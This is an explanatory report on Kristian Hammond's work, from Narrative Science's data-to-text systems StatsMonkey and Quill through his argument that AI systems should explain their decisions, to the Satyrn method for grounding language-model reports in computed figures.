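# Kristian Hammond's case for AI that explains itself in plain language

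## Narrative Science and the idea that machines should put data into words

Kristian Hammond is a computer scientist at Northwestern University and a co-founder of Narrative Science, a company whose software turned tables of figures into written reports. He earned his doctorate at Yale, according to WCSJ2017's *Kristian Hammond*, a speaker biography from a conference of science journalists. Before moving to Northwestern, he founded the University of Chicago's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to XPRIZE's *Kristian Hammond*. In 2010 he and a fellow professor, Larry Birnbaum, started Narrative Science with partners from business. Salesforce, a large business software company, bought the company in 2021 and built its technology into Tableau, a program for analysing and charting data, according to Northwestern University's *Quill*, a promotional account of Narrative Science's main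 product. Since about 2015 Hammond has argued that an AI system should give its reasons in language its users understand, and that a system unable to do so should not be used for decisions that need reasons.

Structured data sit in labelled fields, like the rows and columns of a database or a baseball box score (the table of what each player did in a game). Natural-language generation is the use of software to produce ordinary text, which Hammond's early work did from structured data. *Algorithmic Authors*, a 2015 news article in Communications of the ACM, describes it as the reverse of natural-language processing, which turns raw text into structured data. In machine learning, a program derives its own rules from examples, whereas in older software a person writes them. Those rules can take the form of millions of numerical settings that mean nothing individually. This is a common cause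 of opaque systems, or black boxes, whose users and sometimes makers cannot tell why they gave a particular output. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make the reasons for AI outputs understandable to people.

### From a box score to a story

Narrative Science grew out of a student project. In spring 2009, John Templon, a sportswriter with a background in physics, and Nick Allen, a computer scientist turned journalist, developed StatsMonkey, a program that wrote a recap of a baseball game using only the box score and play-by-play record, as Levin reported in *Sportswriting Is Monkey Business*. The program also supplied a headline and a photograph of the game's most important player, according to the project's website, which NBC Sports Philadelphia quoted. Hammond and Birnbaum, who had helped create StatsMonkey, then founded the company to commercialize it, according to Northwestern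 University's *McCormick Start-Up Featured in BusinessWeek*.

*System and Method for Using Data and Angles to Automatically Generate a Narrative Story* (Birnbaum, Hammond and colleagues, 2013) is a patent that describes the method in detail. Templon, Allen, Birnbaum and Hammond applied for it in May 2010. The program it describes takes the same inputs as StatsMonkey, though that name never appears in the text, and most of the examples come from baseball.

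The program starts from the box score, the inning-by-inning line score and the play-by-play record. Scorers write the play-by-play in terse English with a small fixed vocabulary, so a program can treat it much as it treats numbers. The program can also use season statistics, league records, schedules and betting odds.

From these inputs the program computes what the inventors call derived features, figures that help to pick out what mattered. The one they dwell on is win probability: an estimate, from the record of past games, of each team's chance of winning given the current state of play. The program looks at how far a single play moves that estimate,

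Δp = p(after the play) − p(before the play),

and a large Δp marks a turning point, above all when it reverses which team is the favourite. Another feature, the leverage index, measures how much a play could have changed the game, whether or not it did. It catches missed chances, such as a strikeout that ends an inning with several runners on base. Outside baseball the inventors propose features of the same sort: a company crossing from loss to profit, or quarterly earnings far from the analysts' median forecast. A broken record can even serve as the signal that there is a story to write at all.

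To turn a list of important plays into a story, the inventors gave the program a library of *angles*. An angle is an abstract pattern, such as "come-from-behind victory", "rout" or "pitcher's duel". It contains no wording, and it comes with conditions that the data must meet. A heroic effort in a losing cause, for example, requires an exceptional performance by one player and a defeat for that player's team. Each angle also has an importance value, say from 1 to 10, which the program uses to choose between angles that exclude each other and to put the rest in order. The program then attaches supporting facts, which Birnbaum and colleagues call *points*, to each chosen angle. These are usually the data that satisfied the angle's conditions. Some points are included by convention whatever the angle, so a baseball recap always covers the starting pitcher.

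The program chooses words only at this stage. It works through the structure it has built and retrieves phrases for each angle and point, with alternatives to add variety and to suit the reading level and the reader's side. For example, it can describe the same game as a comeback victory for one team's fans and a heartbreaking late defeat for the other's.

An example with invented names, numbers and thresholds shows the steps together. The Herons beat the Badgers 5–4 at home, and the program has computed the Herons' chance of winning before and after three plays.

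| Play | Before | After | Δp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd inning: Badgers hit a three-run home run and lead 4–0 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.23 |
| 7th inning: Herons, trailing 4–3, strike out with the bases full | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| 9th inning: with two out, Ruiz of the Herons doubles and two runs score | 0.20 | 1.00 | +0.80 |

Suppose that "come-from-behind victory" requires the winner's chance to have dropped below 0.20 at some point, and has importance 8. The game meets this condition in the third inning. "Rout" requires a six-run margin, so it doesn't apply. "Heroic individual performance" has importance 6 and requires one player to have added more than 0.50 to the team's chances, which Ruiz did. But its only supporting point is the double, which the comeback angle already uses, so the patent's rules allow the program to drop or shorten the less important angle. Here the program reduces it to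 a mention of Ruiz in the main sentence. The seventh-inning strikeout has a modest Δp but a high leverage index, so it gets a line further down. For Herons supporters the lead might read: "The Herons came back from four runs down to beat the Badgers 5–4 on Ruiz's two-out double in the ninth." Using the same facts and analysis, the version for Badgers supporters would say that their team lost after leading by four runs and coming within one out of winning.

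### Quill

Quill, the company's commercial product, applied this design to business reports. Stuart Frankel, the chief executive, told SiliconANGLE (2015) that it was "a system driven by the communication goal", meaning that the company first decided what a report had to convey, then worked backwards to the analysis and the data. A later patent, *Automatic Generation of Narratives from Data Using Communication Goals and Narrative Analytics* (Birnbaum, Hammond and colleagues, 2018), describes software that represents goals explicitly, under types such as "describe", "evaluate" and "explain". Each goal points to one or more content blocks. A content block specifies the data, calculations, candidate angles and "blueprints" (phrase patterns with gaps to fill) for one section of the report. Goals also link to one another, because readers tend to have follow-up questions. Someone who learns how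 a shop is performing will want to know whether that is good, and then why. An "explain" goal therefore covers a measure and its drivers, so that a report on falling sales can also identify the product lines responsible.

Because the program starts from the goal, it also analyses only the data that the goal calls for, and the reader does not have to pick out the relevant figure from everything else in the database.

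People supplied most of the knowledge in Quill. Hammond told *Communications of the ACM* that its approach was "old-school AI". The company's staff listed the entities in a subject, such as pitchers, hitters, balls, strikes and runs in baseball, and the relations between them, with varied wordings for each. In a podcast interview, OpenView's *Emerging Tech Roundup with Kris Hammond, Narrative Science* (2015), he said that people who knew how to write configured the system and picked the collections of words it drew on. They also fitted the words to the audience. A private investor would get a portfolio report that covered performance and possible actions in non-technical language, while a fund manager would get the same underlying analysis in technical terms that took account of regulation.

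Because a person wrote the condition for every angle, and the program attached to each angle the facts that triggered it, an engineer could in principle trace a sentence back to the figures that produced it. Software that had learned its phrasing from examples would not keep a record of that connection.

Automation made it possible to publish many more stories. Forbes, one of the company's first clients, could publish a couple of hundred previews of company earnings in a season, each taking a staff writer a few hours. Hammond told OpenView that Quill could produce thousands, each in about a second. Quill also wrote up children's baseball, including a Little League game in California that no newspaper would have sent a reporter to cover. Communications of the ACM reprinted that recap, which has the line "He struck out four, walked two, and surrendered no hits."

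### Why words and not charts

Hammond bases his case for language on the claim that only people with analytical skills can get anything out of data. Cities and governments publish large data sets and call it democratization, but in the podcast he called the result "the meritocratization of data". Businesses have the same problem with their own data. A company may spend tens of millions of dollars on collecting and analysing data and still depend on a few specialists to read the dashboard, work out what is going on and write it up for everybody else. Birnbaum and colleagues also write in their later patent that spreadsheets and graphs help only those who understand them.

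Hammond told OpenView that the notion that everyone must be data literate "is ridiculous". He argued that a person who knows how to run a country or a business should not also need to know about noise in a time series. He also said that people in the same job go through the same kind of spreadsheet in the same way month after month, so software can do the analysis.

Hammond's favourite illustration is the Chicago lakefront, where the city publishes sensor readings from its beaches. Narrative Science built a system that took a resident's zip code and returned a few sentences about the nearest beach, with advice to try another one half a mile up the shore if the readings looked bad. He used the beaches again at the EmTech MIT conference in November 2017, along with the example of people who run a deli. MIT Technology Review's *Every Spreadsheet Has a Narrative to Tell* (2017) reported him saying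 that they should get reports with advice about what to do next, based on data they would never sit down to study. In the abstract of *Humanizing the Machine with Language*, a talk he gave to a workshop on AI for lawyers in 2021, Hammond writes that most people struggle to understand what the results of AI methods mean, "or even the numbers behind them", and proposes using language to help them understand.

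The premise about skills seems right, at least for beach sensors and shop accounts, but it does not quite establish that results should reach people as sentences. If people cannot analyse data, someone or something has to do it for them, but the result could also be a picture. A map of the lakefront with each beach in green or red would spare residents the spreadsheet too, and Hammond's examples compare a finished text with raw data far more often than with a good picture. Text also has a drawback, which is that a reader who gets three sentences sees only what the program selected, from the angle it chose. The Herons and the Badgers show how much those choices can vary. Someone who has the full chart and the skill to read it can at least notice what the sentences left out.

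### What experiments found

Before Narrative Science existed, researchers had tested whether neonatal intensive care staff do better with text or with graphs. Monitors in these units continuously record a premature baby's heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and staff usually see the readings as trend lines. In *A Comparison of Graphical and Textual Presentations of Time Series Data to Support Medical Decision Making in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2005), Law, Freer, Hunter and colleagues gave forty doctors and nurses a series of clinical scenarios and asked them to pick the appropriate actions from a list. Half the scenarios came with graphs and half with summaries written by human experts. The staff chose better actions with the summaries, though they tended to prefer the graphs.

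Experts wrote those texts, however, and the question for a company like Narrative Science was whether software could match them. Portet, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic Generation of Textual Summaries from Neonatal Intensive Care Data*, built a program, BT-45, that summarised about 45 minutes of monitor readings and events such as drug doses. They then compared its texts with human ones and with graphs, away from the ward. Human texts again led to better decisions than graphs, while the computer's texts did about as well as graphs. Hammond and his co-inventors knew this literature, since their first patent (Birnbaum and colleagues) cites the BT-45 paper and a related comparison, *When a Graph is Poorer than 100 Words*.

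Computer-generated text did better in a newer experiment, reported in *Natural Language Generation Enhances Human Decision-Making with Uncertain Information* (Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser, 2016). In it, 442 adults made decisions from weather forecasts presented as graphics, computer-generated text or both. On average, people decided better with the text than with the graphics, and best with both.

These results partly support Hammond, though none of the experiments tested Quill. Text can work better than a graph, even for trained clinicians, who should need it least. But the gap between the experts' summaries and BT-45's suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing the right information and connecting it well. Hammond would probably agree, since he told *Communications of the ACM* that the task is "not just about converting numbers to language". The 2016 result also counts against treating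 words and charts as rivals.

### Explaining the world and explaining the machine

Quill could write only about subjects for which it had structured data. Hammond told OpenView that clients sometimes wanted a report, such as a performance review, for which they had plenty of text but nothing "structured, well behaved, and normalized", so Quill could not write it. StatsMonkey had shown the same weakness on a smaller scale. In its early form it missed unexpected events and subtle details, according to an NPR report relayed by NBC Sports Philadelphia, because it could not report anything at the ballpark that the scorers had no field for. By 2015 Narrative Science was taking some facts from news headlines, such as the hiring or firing of an executive, and relating them to movements in the share price, but this was still far from reading the articles themselves or judging whether their sources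 were reliable.

Within that limit, Quill explained events in the world, and Hammond often used the word "explain". In O'Reilly's *Kristian Hammond on truly democratizing data and the value of AI*, another podcast, he said that his company told people "what has happened in the world through a view of that data". A Quill report might explain why a shop's sales fell, but not why the software had picked that cause over another or which angles it had rejected.

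Explaining data is different from explaining the machine's own reasoning, but a good explanation of the data can easily pass for an explanation of the reasoning. Suppose a bank's opaque system rejects a loan application, and a separate program in the style of Quill writes the letter. The letter includes the fact that the applicant's income fell by 12 percent last year. That fact comes straight from structured data, and anyone would accept it as a reason. But the system may have given income almost no weight and rejected the application because of the applicant's postcode, in which case the letter would not explain the decision.

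Hammond was already concerned with the second kind of explanation in 2015. In the OpenView interview, he said he loved Watson, IBM's question-answering system, but complained that it had a hard time explaining its answers. "An answer alone can't be trusted," he said. He predicted that even brilliant AI systems would always need to be able to explain what they had done.

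## Why Hammond says an AI system must explain itself

In *What is artificial intelligence?* (2015), a column published a few weeks before the podcast, Hammond described Watson's method with approval. Watson searches thousands of pieces of text for patterns that each lend a little support to a possible answer, then adds up the support into a level of confidence. Watson reasons differently from a person, but Hammond wrote that a program can be AI without being "smart like us". But its method makes its conclusions hard to explain. When a conclusion rests on thousands of scraps of evidence, no single scrap is the reason for it, and nobody would read the whole list.

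Hammond told OpenView that explanation would determine whether people partner with AI systems or are "ruled or run by" them. He returned to this in his October 2015 column, *How machines and humans will coexist in the future*. Most of the column is about comforting theories of work, all of which assume that machines will always lack something, such as creativity or empathy. Hammond sees no reason to believe this, and cites the cognitive scientist Maggie Boden's remark that anyone who denies that a machine could model human thought must believe that minds are the product of "magic". So he expects machines to become very capable, and he thinks this will make people need explanations from them even more. He worries about a world in which people follow the dictates of systems that are "exceedingly good at what they do" but give no reasons.

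The fullest version of the argument is a column from January 2017, *Artificial Intelligence: Transparency isn't just a trend* (2017). Hammond had noticed that academics, businesses and government bodies, who seldom agree on anything, were all asking for transparency. Researchers were giving talks on how to unpack the results of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Chief information officers were asking him how to deploy software that nobody could understand. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had just requested proposals for what he called "explanatory A.I." He never numbered the steps of his argument, but together with his remarks from 2015 it comes to this:

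1. People cannot judge an answer without the reasons for it.
2. People who cannot judge a system's answers can only obey them.
3. People will not fully trust or respect such a system, and without trust the adoption of AI will stall.
4. Therefore, nobody should deploy a system whose reasoning they cannot explain.

Steps 2 and 3 are in some tension, since people cannot both obey a system and refuse to adopt it. Hammond may have different people in mind, such as a clerk who has to obey the software an employer has installed and an executive who can decline to buy any. Still, step 2 is about who is in charge and step 3 is about an industry's prospects, so the rule could still stand if one were dropped.

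### Knowing what a system does

Hammond writes that a company must understand what a system is doing, even if it does not know how the system does it "at a detailed algorithmic level". He later compared this to using a mobile phone, as Allen, Calvert and colleagues report in *The Marketing Leader's Guide to Analytics and AI*, a collection from Northwestern's business school that seems to date from 2020. Most people don't know how a phone encodes its signal, but they know what it can do for them and that it will stop working if they don't charge it.

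In the same way, an executive does not need to understand backpropagation, a procedure for adjusting a neural network's settings during training. But the executive should know that deep learning is extremely good at recognising patterns, that it needs hundreds of thousands of examples, and that the finished system cannot show which features it picked up on. Hammond thinks this is enough to conclude that deep learning is unsuitable for decisions that somebody will have to explain or audit.

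The phone comparison covers only part of what the rule requires. It concerns what a kind of device can and can't do, but someone refused a mortgage wants the reason for that one decision. Hammond's opponents could also use the example. People rely on phones without any explanation because phones work and a failed call is obvious at once.

### Three levels of transparency

In the 2017 column, Hammond distinguishes three levels of capability for individual decisions. His main example is software that looks for fraud by a company's vendors. To compare the levels, this report uses an invented case in which the software flags a vendor that has sent 14 invoices in six weeks, each for slightly less than $10,000, and whose bank account also belongs to one of the company's employees.

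The lowest level is auditability, which the column prints as "Audibility". The clerk sees only the alert, but the system keeps a "logic trace", and the analysts who designed the system can look up which checks the vendor failed and on what figures. If the vendor protests, the analysts can find out whether something went wrong.

At the middle level, articulation, the system itself names the few features that mattered and how they worked together. It tells the clerk that the alert is based on the 14 invoices and the shared bank account, and that neither would have been enough alone. Hammond explicitly rules out a picture of "the ten thousand pieces of evidence" behind a conclusion, so a full printout of Watson's evidence would not meet this standard.

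At the highest level, explain and consider, the system also explains why each feature suggests fraud. Invoices of $10,000 or more need a second signature, so a run of slightly smaller ones could mean someone is avoiding the check. The system also lists other explanations, such as a genuine contract paid in instalments. The clerk can then ask, "What about X?" For example, the purchasing department might have capped all orders at $10,000 that quarter. The system should then give the invoices less weight and reconsider whether the shared account alone justifies an alert.

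This last ability is much harder to build than the others. Hammond wants it because the data or the model will lack some relevant facts. But a model with no input for purchasing caps cannot calculate what a cap would change without some wider knowledge of how businesses work.

Hammond hoped that Elemental Cognition would provide something like this. David Ferrucci, who had led the work on Watson, founded the company to build systems that understand language and can give rich explanations for their answers. In *Why this company will help change the future of artificial intelligence*, Hammond writes that machines had learned to recognise things, such as an object in a picture or a fraudulent transaction, but that companies could not connect this to their own rules and reasoning. He suspected that Ferrucci would add a system that could draw inferences from the outputs of machine learning. He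 based this guess on the company's website and his faith in Ferrucci as an engineer, and he did not explain how the two parts would fit together.

People had written the conditions for each of Quill's choices, so it could meet at least the lowest level, the audit. *Narrative Science's AI Beliefs* (2015), a blog post about the company's free booklet *Practical Artificial Intelligence For Dummies*, describes a logic trace in Quill that lets people see why the program made its choices. An engineer could record every multiplication in a neural network, but the record would contain no logic that a person could follow. In 2017 Hammond described deep learning models as so opaque that practitioners disagreed about what the models were doing. By his standards, then, deep learning could not meet even the lowest level.

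A system that offers only an audit satisfies the deployment rule, since the company can explain the system's decisions if it makes the effort. But it does little about the worry in step 2. Neither the clerk who receives the alert nor the vendor has any reasons to weigh unless an analyst opens the trace and tells them what the reasons were.

### Photo tags, mortgages and arrests

Hammond introduces the rule with the words "Above all else", but he later makes an exception. He writes that systems that cannot explain themselves are still powerful, and companies may use them where nobody needs an explanation, such as for tagging Facebook photos. The same system would be wrong for deciding whether an applicant is creditworthy, because the applicant may question the answer. He says little depends on the photo tags, but people's livelihoods depend on systems that handle business decisions.

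An AI system's technique determines whether it can give an explanation, but only some uses require one. In the Allen and colleagues guide, Hammond is less strict about mortgages. He points out that a deep learning system can approve or reject an applicant but can't explain why, and he tells executives to ask themselves "if that is okay".

Police use of face recognition is a harder case, because the technique is harmless in Hammond's example but can harm people here. *Data Bias and Fair ML*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, describes a Black woman whom police arrested and charged after face recognition software matched her to a suspect in an armed robbery and carjacking. She was eight months pregnant and had no connection with the crime. According to the slides, the police arrested her because they trusted a supposedly objective identification by software that had learned mainly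 from white faces.

If the need for an explanation depends on how a system is used, this case clearly belongs with mortgages, and Hammond's phrase "facial recognition photo tagging" should not be taken to exempt face recognition in general. It is less clear that an explanation from the software would have helped. People are bad at saying how they recognise a face, and a list of matching measurements around the eyes and jaw might only have made the match look more scientific. The software's error rate on Black women would have been more useful to the police.

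Hammond knew about this kind of failure. In 2016 he wrote an article on sources of bias in AI, including learning from a skewed sample, according to The American Genius' *What can we do about bias in AI?*. The American Genius suggests that this may be why HP's motion trackers failed to follow faces with darker skin. Testing a system on different groups of people would reveal such a fault even if the system couldn't explain itself.

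However, "What about X?" would have been a good question in the pregnant woman's case. A detective could have considered whether any witness had described a visibly pregnant suspect, which the matching software had no way to do. This suggests applying Hammond's highest level to the whole procedure that leads to an arrest, including the people as well as the software.

### Judging a system by its results

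Hammond complains in the 2017 column that people, "mostly vendors", had been arguing that AI systems should be accepted on performance alone. In some fields, performance is enough. Institutional Investor's *We will never fully understand how AI works* describes one example, ProGen, a neural network with 1.2 billion parameters that learned from 280 million protein sequences. Nobody can trace a specific output to specific inputs, but computational biologists accept the results because they can make a protein in the laboratory and see whether it works. An explanation from the model would add little to that test.

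Step 1 is therefore too strong, because people can judge some answers by checking them. Hammond's own story about a biased hiring filter fits this. Allen and colleagues report that Amazon trained the filter on the résumés and performance reviews of its staff, and that it learned to penalise women because reviewers had sometimes rated them lower than similarly qualified men. By their account, the company noticed the problem when it started feeding résumés through the system, without needing the system to give reasons.

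A system's average accuracy doesn't show which of its decisions are wrong. If a lending system is right 95 percent of the time, it gets about 50 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and a loan officer who saw its reasons might catch a few of those errors. The bank also can't fully check the 95 percent figure, because it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

In his own reply, Hammond grants that the opaque system "might perform accurately" on mortgages but rejects it anyway because it can't give the applicant a useful explanation. His objection therefore doesn't depend on the system making errors. It shifts the argument from whether people can tell that an answer is right, the subject of Step 1, to what a lender owes someone it refuses. This second claim seems stronger because better performance can't refute it, but it applies only where someone is entitled to a reason.

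People also have a practical need for a system's reasons, because they use them to fix it. The blog post *Narrative Science's AI Beliefs* argues that people won't know how to prevent the next wrong answer if they don't know how the system reached the last one. A firm mentioned in IFTF's *Future Now* rejected a machine-learning system that was 20 percent better than its existing method because the firm did not understand the system well enough to improve it further.

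### Experts who don't explain themselves either

"Only obey" in step 2 is an exaggeration for anyone with a choice. Patients take pills on a doctor's word, and drivers let mechanics replace parts they have never heard of, but they can get a second opinion or ignore the advice. Most people would not say that doctors and mechanics rule them. The phrase is closer to the truth for a clerk whose employer requires the software, or for a mortgage applicant when every bank uses the same system to assess applicants.

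Asking people for their reasons may not help much anyway. IFTF calls humans black boxes too, and cites a study in which judges granted parole in about 65 percent of cases just after a food break and almost none just before one. Few of the judges would have given hunger as a reason. Other researchers have disputed that hunger caused the pattern, but hardly anyone disputes that people can be wrong about their own motives. Big Medium's *The dark secret at the heart of AI* questions whether people, who explain their own thinking so badly, can train a machine to do it better.

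Hammond does not address this objection in his columns, but his comparison of machines with human colleagues partly answers it. He writes that the ability to ask "What about X?" is crucial in working with people and will be just as crucial with intelligent systems. A patient, for example, can mention an allergy and see whether the doctor changes the prescription. This tests the advice itself, so it is useful even if the doctor is mistaken about what first brought the drug to mind. But it works only for the highest of Hammond's levels. A system that merely states its reasons could be as wrong about them as a hungry judge, and experiments are needed to find out whether machine explanations are faithful.

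### Trust without good grounds

The prediction in step 3 has held up poorly. Opaque systems have spread widely since 2017, above all large language models, the neural networks that write by predicting the next piece of text. Hammond did have some evidence for his forecast, because executives had come to him with doubts. Researchers quoted in Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* also expected most citizens to distrust a system if told only that it was safe and that nobody could explain it. But people often use things they say they would not trust.

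Opacity can even make people trust a system more. Florian Zettelmeyer, a marketing professor who also contributed to the Allen and colleagues guide, says managers tend to defer to experts when a result comes from a complicated analysis. The guide warns that because neural networks are black boxes, people may become more inclined to trust their output without asking whether a strange result comes from how the model was built or trained.

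Hammond partly concedes this in the 2017 column. Early on he writes that without explanation "we are blindly trusting" systems that many people don't understand, and near the end that without transparency users will be "hard-pressed to fully trust" them. The two statements are compatible if full trust means trust with good grounds. But companies can sell software to people who trust it blindly, so adoption need not stall.

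Dropping step 3 weakens Hammond's forecast more than his rule. The rule would hardly be necessary if buyers refused opaque systems on their own, but if they accept them too easily, the market will not enforce it and more people will end up in the position that worries him in step 2. His later comments fit this bleaker possibility better. He told the business school that vendors have no incentive to explain how their products work, and that it is easier for them if "you know how things work and nobody else does". He advised executives to keep asking basic questions, even if they sound naive, and to distrust anyone who makes promises before answering them in simple language.

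### The man who sold explanations

Hammond had a commercial interest in this argument. He was chief scientist of Narrative Science, which sold machine-written explanations and stood to gain if customers came to insist on them. He told O'Reilly that Quill's reports included "an explanation about why it believes this to be the case".

Hammond himself raises the objection, in the 2017 column, that he believes in explanation because it serves his business. He answers that "the causality is reversed" and writes that the business exists because he and his colleagues believed that people who work with data and intelligent systems need transparency.

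That may well be true, but the public record isn't enough to settle it. The company dates from 2010, and his statements about opaque AI systems date from 2015 and later. Its original product also explained baseball games and company accounts, not the decisions of opaque models. His motives have no bearing on whether a bank owes its applicants a reason. They matter more for step 3, where much of his evidence comes from his own conversations with executives. Executives who talk to the chief scientist of an explanation company are probably more worried about explanations than most.

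## Hammond's work with large language models: computing the facts before writing them

Quill calculated its figures before it chose any words. A large language model can write a report on the same subject without calculating anything, because it builds a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its prose may be better than Quill's, but its figures may be wrong. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on such a model. It gave the public the fluent software that Hammond had wanted, but without the analysis that was supposed to come first.

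### Hammond's statements since 2022

Hammond tested ChatGPT on the master's degree in AI that he directs. It described a two-year course, a common length, but the real one takes 15 months. It also left out the degree's partnerships with industry. He told a panel about this in January 2023, according to Northwestern Engineering's *How ChatGPT Could Impact Law and Legal Services Delivery* (2023). He said statistical methods were good for conventional wisdom but ran into problems with "the bespoke, or the unique". That is a serious weakness in a report on data, since its readers usually want to know what is particular to their own shop or state. He added that ChatGPT "may never be capable of genuine reasoning".

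In April 2023, Hammond called language models "more fluency engines than information systems", according to Northwestern Engineering's *Fluency vs. Fact* (2023). He also described a safer way to use them, which is to have a model only put into words facts that somebody can guarantee. Then "you've got control over the knowledge", he said, whereas people who use a model to find the facts are "hoping for the best". Later that year, in Northwestern Engineering's *As Technology like ChatGPT Evolves, Considering the Implications for Northwestern*, he said that nobody had designed these systems to tell the truth, and that training one on a law firm's contracts would not teach it to reason like a lawyer.

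He kept to this view in 2024 and 2025. In July 2024 he told The New York Times that chatbots have trouble with maths because "they were never designed to do it", according to CASMI, the Northwestern research centre he directs. That August he called hallucinations (confident false statements) a feature of the technology, not a bug. *Riding the AI Wave*, a profile in Northwestern's magazine in autumn 2025, quotes him as saying that chatbots "aren't reasoning. They just hold words together" (Morris, 2025). He gave the example of asking an AI search engine about a solar eclipse in March 2025. It described the previous year's eclipse, which more people had written about. He caught the mistake only because such a large eclipse would have been in the news.

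The warning about hallucination has held up better than the one about reasoning. In October 2024 Hammond himself wrote a commentary on OpenAI's new reasoning model, which CASMI published under a title that said the model "Bridges the Gap Between Conversation and Reasoning". Language models have since become strong at mathematics, including research mathematics, so their origin in word prediction was a poor guide to what they could learn. But a model that can calculate a figure may still guess it, and a reader can't tell from the prose whether the figure was calculated.

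Since 2022 Hammond has said little about explanation itself. On the April 2023 panel it was David Leake, a computer scientist at Indiana University, who brought up the European right to an explanation of automated decisions. Leake suggested combining language models with an interpretable system so that people could assess the results. In 2025, in Northwestern Engineering's *AI-Infused Justice for All?*, Hammond cautioned against letting AI into judges' decisions and gave bias as his reason. He could also have cited his 2017 rule, under which a defendant is owed an account of the judgment.

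Recently, Hammond has been concerned more with how AI affects people's own thinking. In Northwestern Engineering's *The Future of AI-Enhanced Education*, also from 2025, he said that AI in teaching should ask questions and comment on work, and that its accuracy would then matter less than whether it made students think. He told Morris that systems could offer several perspectives on a difficult question and let users reach their own conclusions. This resembles the alternatives in his highest level of transparency, explain and consider, but offering several perspectives does not explain how the system produced them.

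The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) makes people outside a system responsible for finding out how it works. Hammond launched the centre in 2022 with the safety-testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, which committed $7 million over three years. Under CASMI's published evaluation framework, investigators establish facts about a system's data, its algorithms and how it deals with users before judging its effects on the goals and values of the field that uses it. A system that gives no reasons could pass this evaluation if it did no harm. CASMI also funded the project in which Hammond's group applied his April 2023 distinction.

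### How Satyrn writes a report

*SATYRN* (Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, 2024), a paper with Hammond as its last author, describes a method called analytics augmented generation. The name adapts retrieval augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Retrieval works only if somebody has already written the answer down. There may be no document that compares California's wildfires with other states' in a given year, but the comparison can be calculated from a database of fires. Satyrn, the group's program, does the calculation with ordinary software and gives the results to the model.

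The paper's wildfire data consist of 2.3 million records of American fires from 1992 to 2020. Someone first has to label the data in a description that Sterbentz and colleagues call a *ring*. The ring for this database defines two kinds of thing, State and Wildfire, and records which columns hold their attributes and how the two connect. It also gives each attribute a type. Size is "arithmetic", so Satyrn can average it, while a state's name is an identifier, which can't be averaged. The ring also supplies units, such as acres, and readable names to replace the column headings. An earlier paper, *Lightweight Knowledge Representations for Automating Data Analysis* (2023), set out the idea of labelling data by the kinds of analysis they allow.

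A user then asks for a type of report, a subject, a measure and any filters, for example a ranking of California against other states by average wildfire size. For each type of report Satyrn has a blueprint that lists the facts to include. A ranking needs the subject's own value and rank, the top three, the distance from the highest, the average, minimum and maximum, and whether the subject is above average. Satyrn fills in a ready-made analysis plan for each of these. The plan for the average size of fires in each state in 2020 has four steps:

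1. Retrieve the size and year of each wildfire and the name of its state.
2. Keep the fires from 2020.
3. Group them by state.
4. Average the sizes in each group.

Satyrn translates the plan into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. With invented column names, the query would look roughly like this:

```
SELECT state.name, AVG(wildfire.size)
FROM wildfire JOIN state ON wildfire.state_id = state.id
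WHERE wildfire.year = 2020
GROUP BY state.name
```

The second line joins the table of fires to the table of states. The plan doesn't include this join because Satyrn takes it from the ring, so the same plan can work for wildfires, rents and court cases.

The database returns numbers, and Satyrn puts them into template sentences. In an example about Oregon, these include "The median fire size for Oregon is 280.00 acres" and "Oregon is ranked 4 according to median fire size." Satyrn uses the language model only after this step, giving it the sentences and instructing it to use no other facts and to write for an educated reader who may not know technical terms. The model's report on Oregon gives the state's rank, its median of 280 acres and the three states with higher medians, in smooth paragraphs.

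Satyrn's blueprints and templates derive from Quill, but the language model has replaced the library of phrases that Narrative Science's staff had to write. The model also has less freedom in Satyrn than in Code Interpreter, OpenAI's tool that lets GPT-4 write and run its own programs on a user's files. In Code Interpreter the model decides what to calculate and how, while Satyrn always runs the same calculations for the same request.

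### Testing it against GPT-4

Sterbentz and colleagues generated 200 reports on data from eight domains, including health care, housing, education and the courts. Each report was a ranking, a comparison between two dates or a comparison with a benchmark. Two of the researchers picked out the claims in each report, more than 3,200 in all, and sorted them into three classes. A *factual* claim follows from the data, a *refuted* claim contradicts them, and a *confabulated* claim has no basis in the facts supplied. The two researchers agreed well, with a score of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

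| Method | Language model | Factual | Refuted | Confabulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no data | GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 42% |
| Code Interpreter | GPT-4 | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Satyrn, results as tables | Mistral-7B | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Satyrn, results as tables | Mixtral-8x7B | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Satyrn, results as tables | GPT-4 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| Satyrn, results as sentences | Mistral-7B | 89% | 4% | 7% |
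| Satyrn, results as sentences | Mixtral-8x7B | 86% | 3% | 10% |
| Satyrn, results as sentences | GPT-4 | 86% | 1% | 13% |

The most important difference is in the refuted column. About a third of Code Interpreter's claims contradicted the data, compared with 1 percent for Satyrn, which used the same GPT-4 model. Not everything in the confabulated column is false, because the researchers included opinions, recommendations and even correct definitions if the prompt had not supplied them. GPT-4 alone, with no data, often left blanks, and in one report it wrote that the poverty rate had changed from "X%" to "Y%".

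An automatic scoring program rated the fluency of the reports, and its scores support Hammond's point about fluency engines, because GPT-4 alone wrote more fluently than Mistral-7B with Satyrn's sentences but was much less accurate. GPT-4 scored 0.93 out of 1 for fluency, although fewer than half its claims were factual. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that runs on a single graphics card, scored 0.89, and 89 percent of its claims were factual.

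The rows marked "tables" come from a version of Satyrn that skipped the template sentences and gave the model the raw query results. Mistral-7B fell from 89 to 55 percent, while GPT-4 fell only from 86 to 83. This is weak evidence for Hammond's case for words over tables, because the tables were very poor. In the paper's example, about poverty in Lake County, Illinois, the headings are strings of database code, and only the template sentences show which figure belongs to 2010 and which to 2020. So Mistral-7B lacked information as well as readable wording, and GPT-4 was better at guessing what was missing. For GPT-4, nearly all the gain came from having the right numbers.

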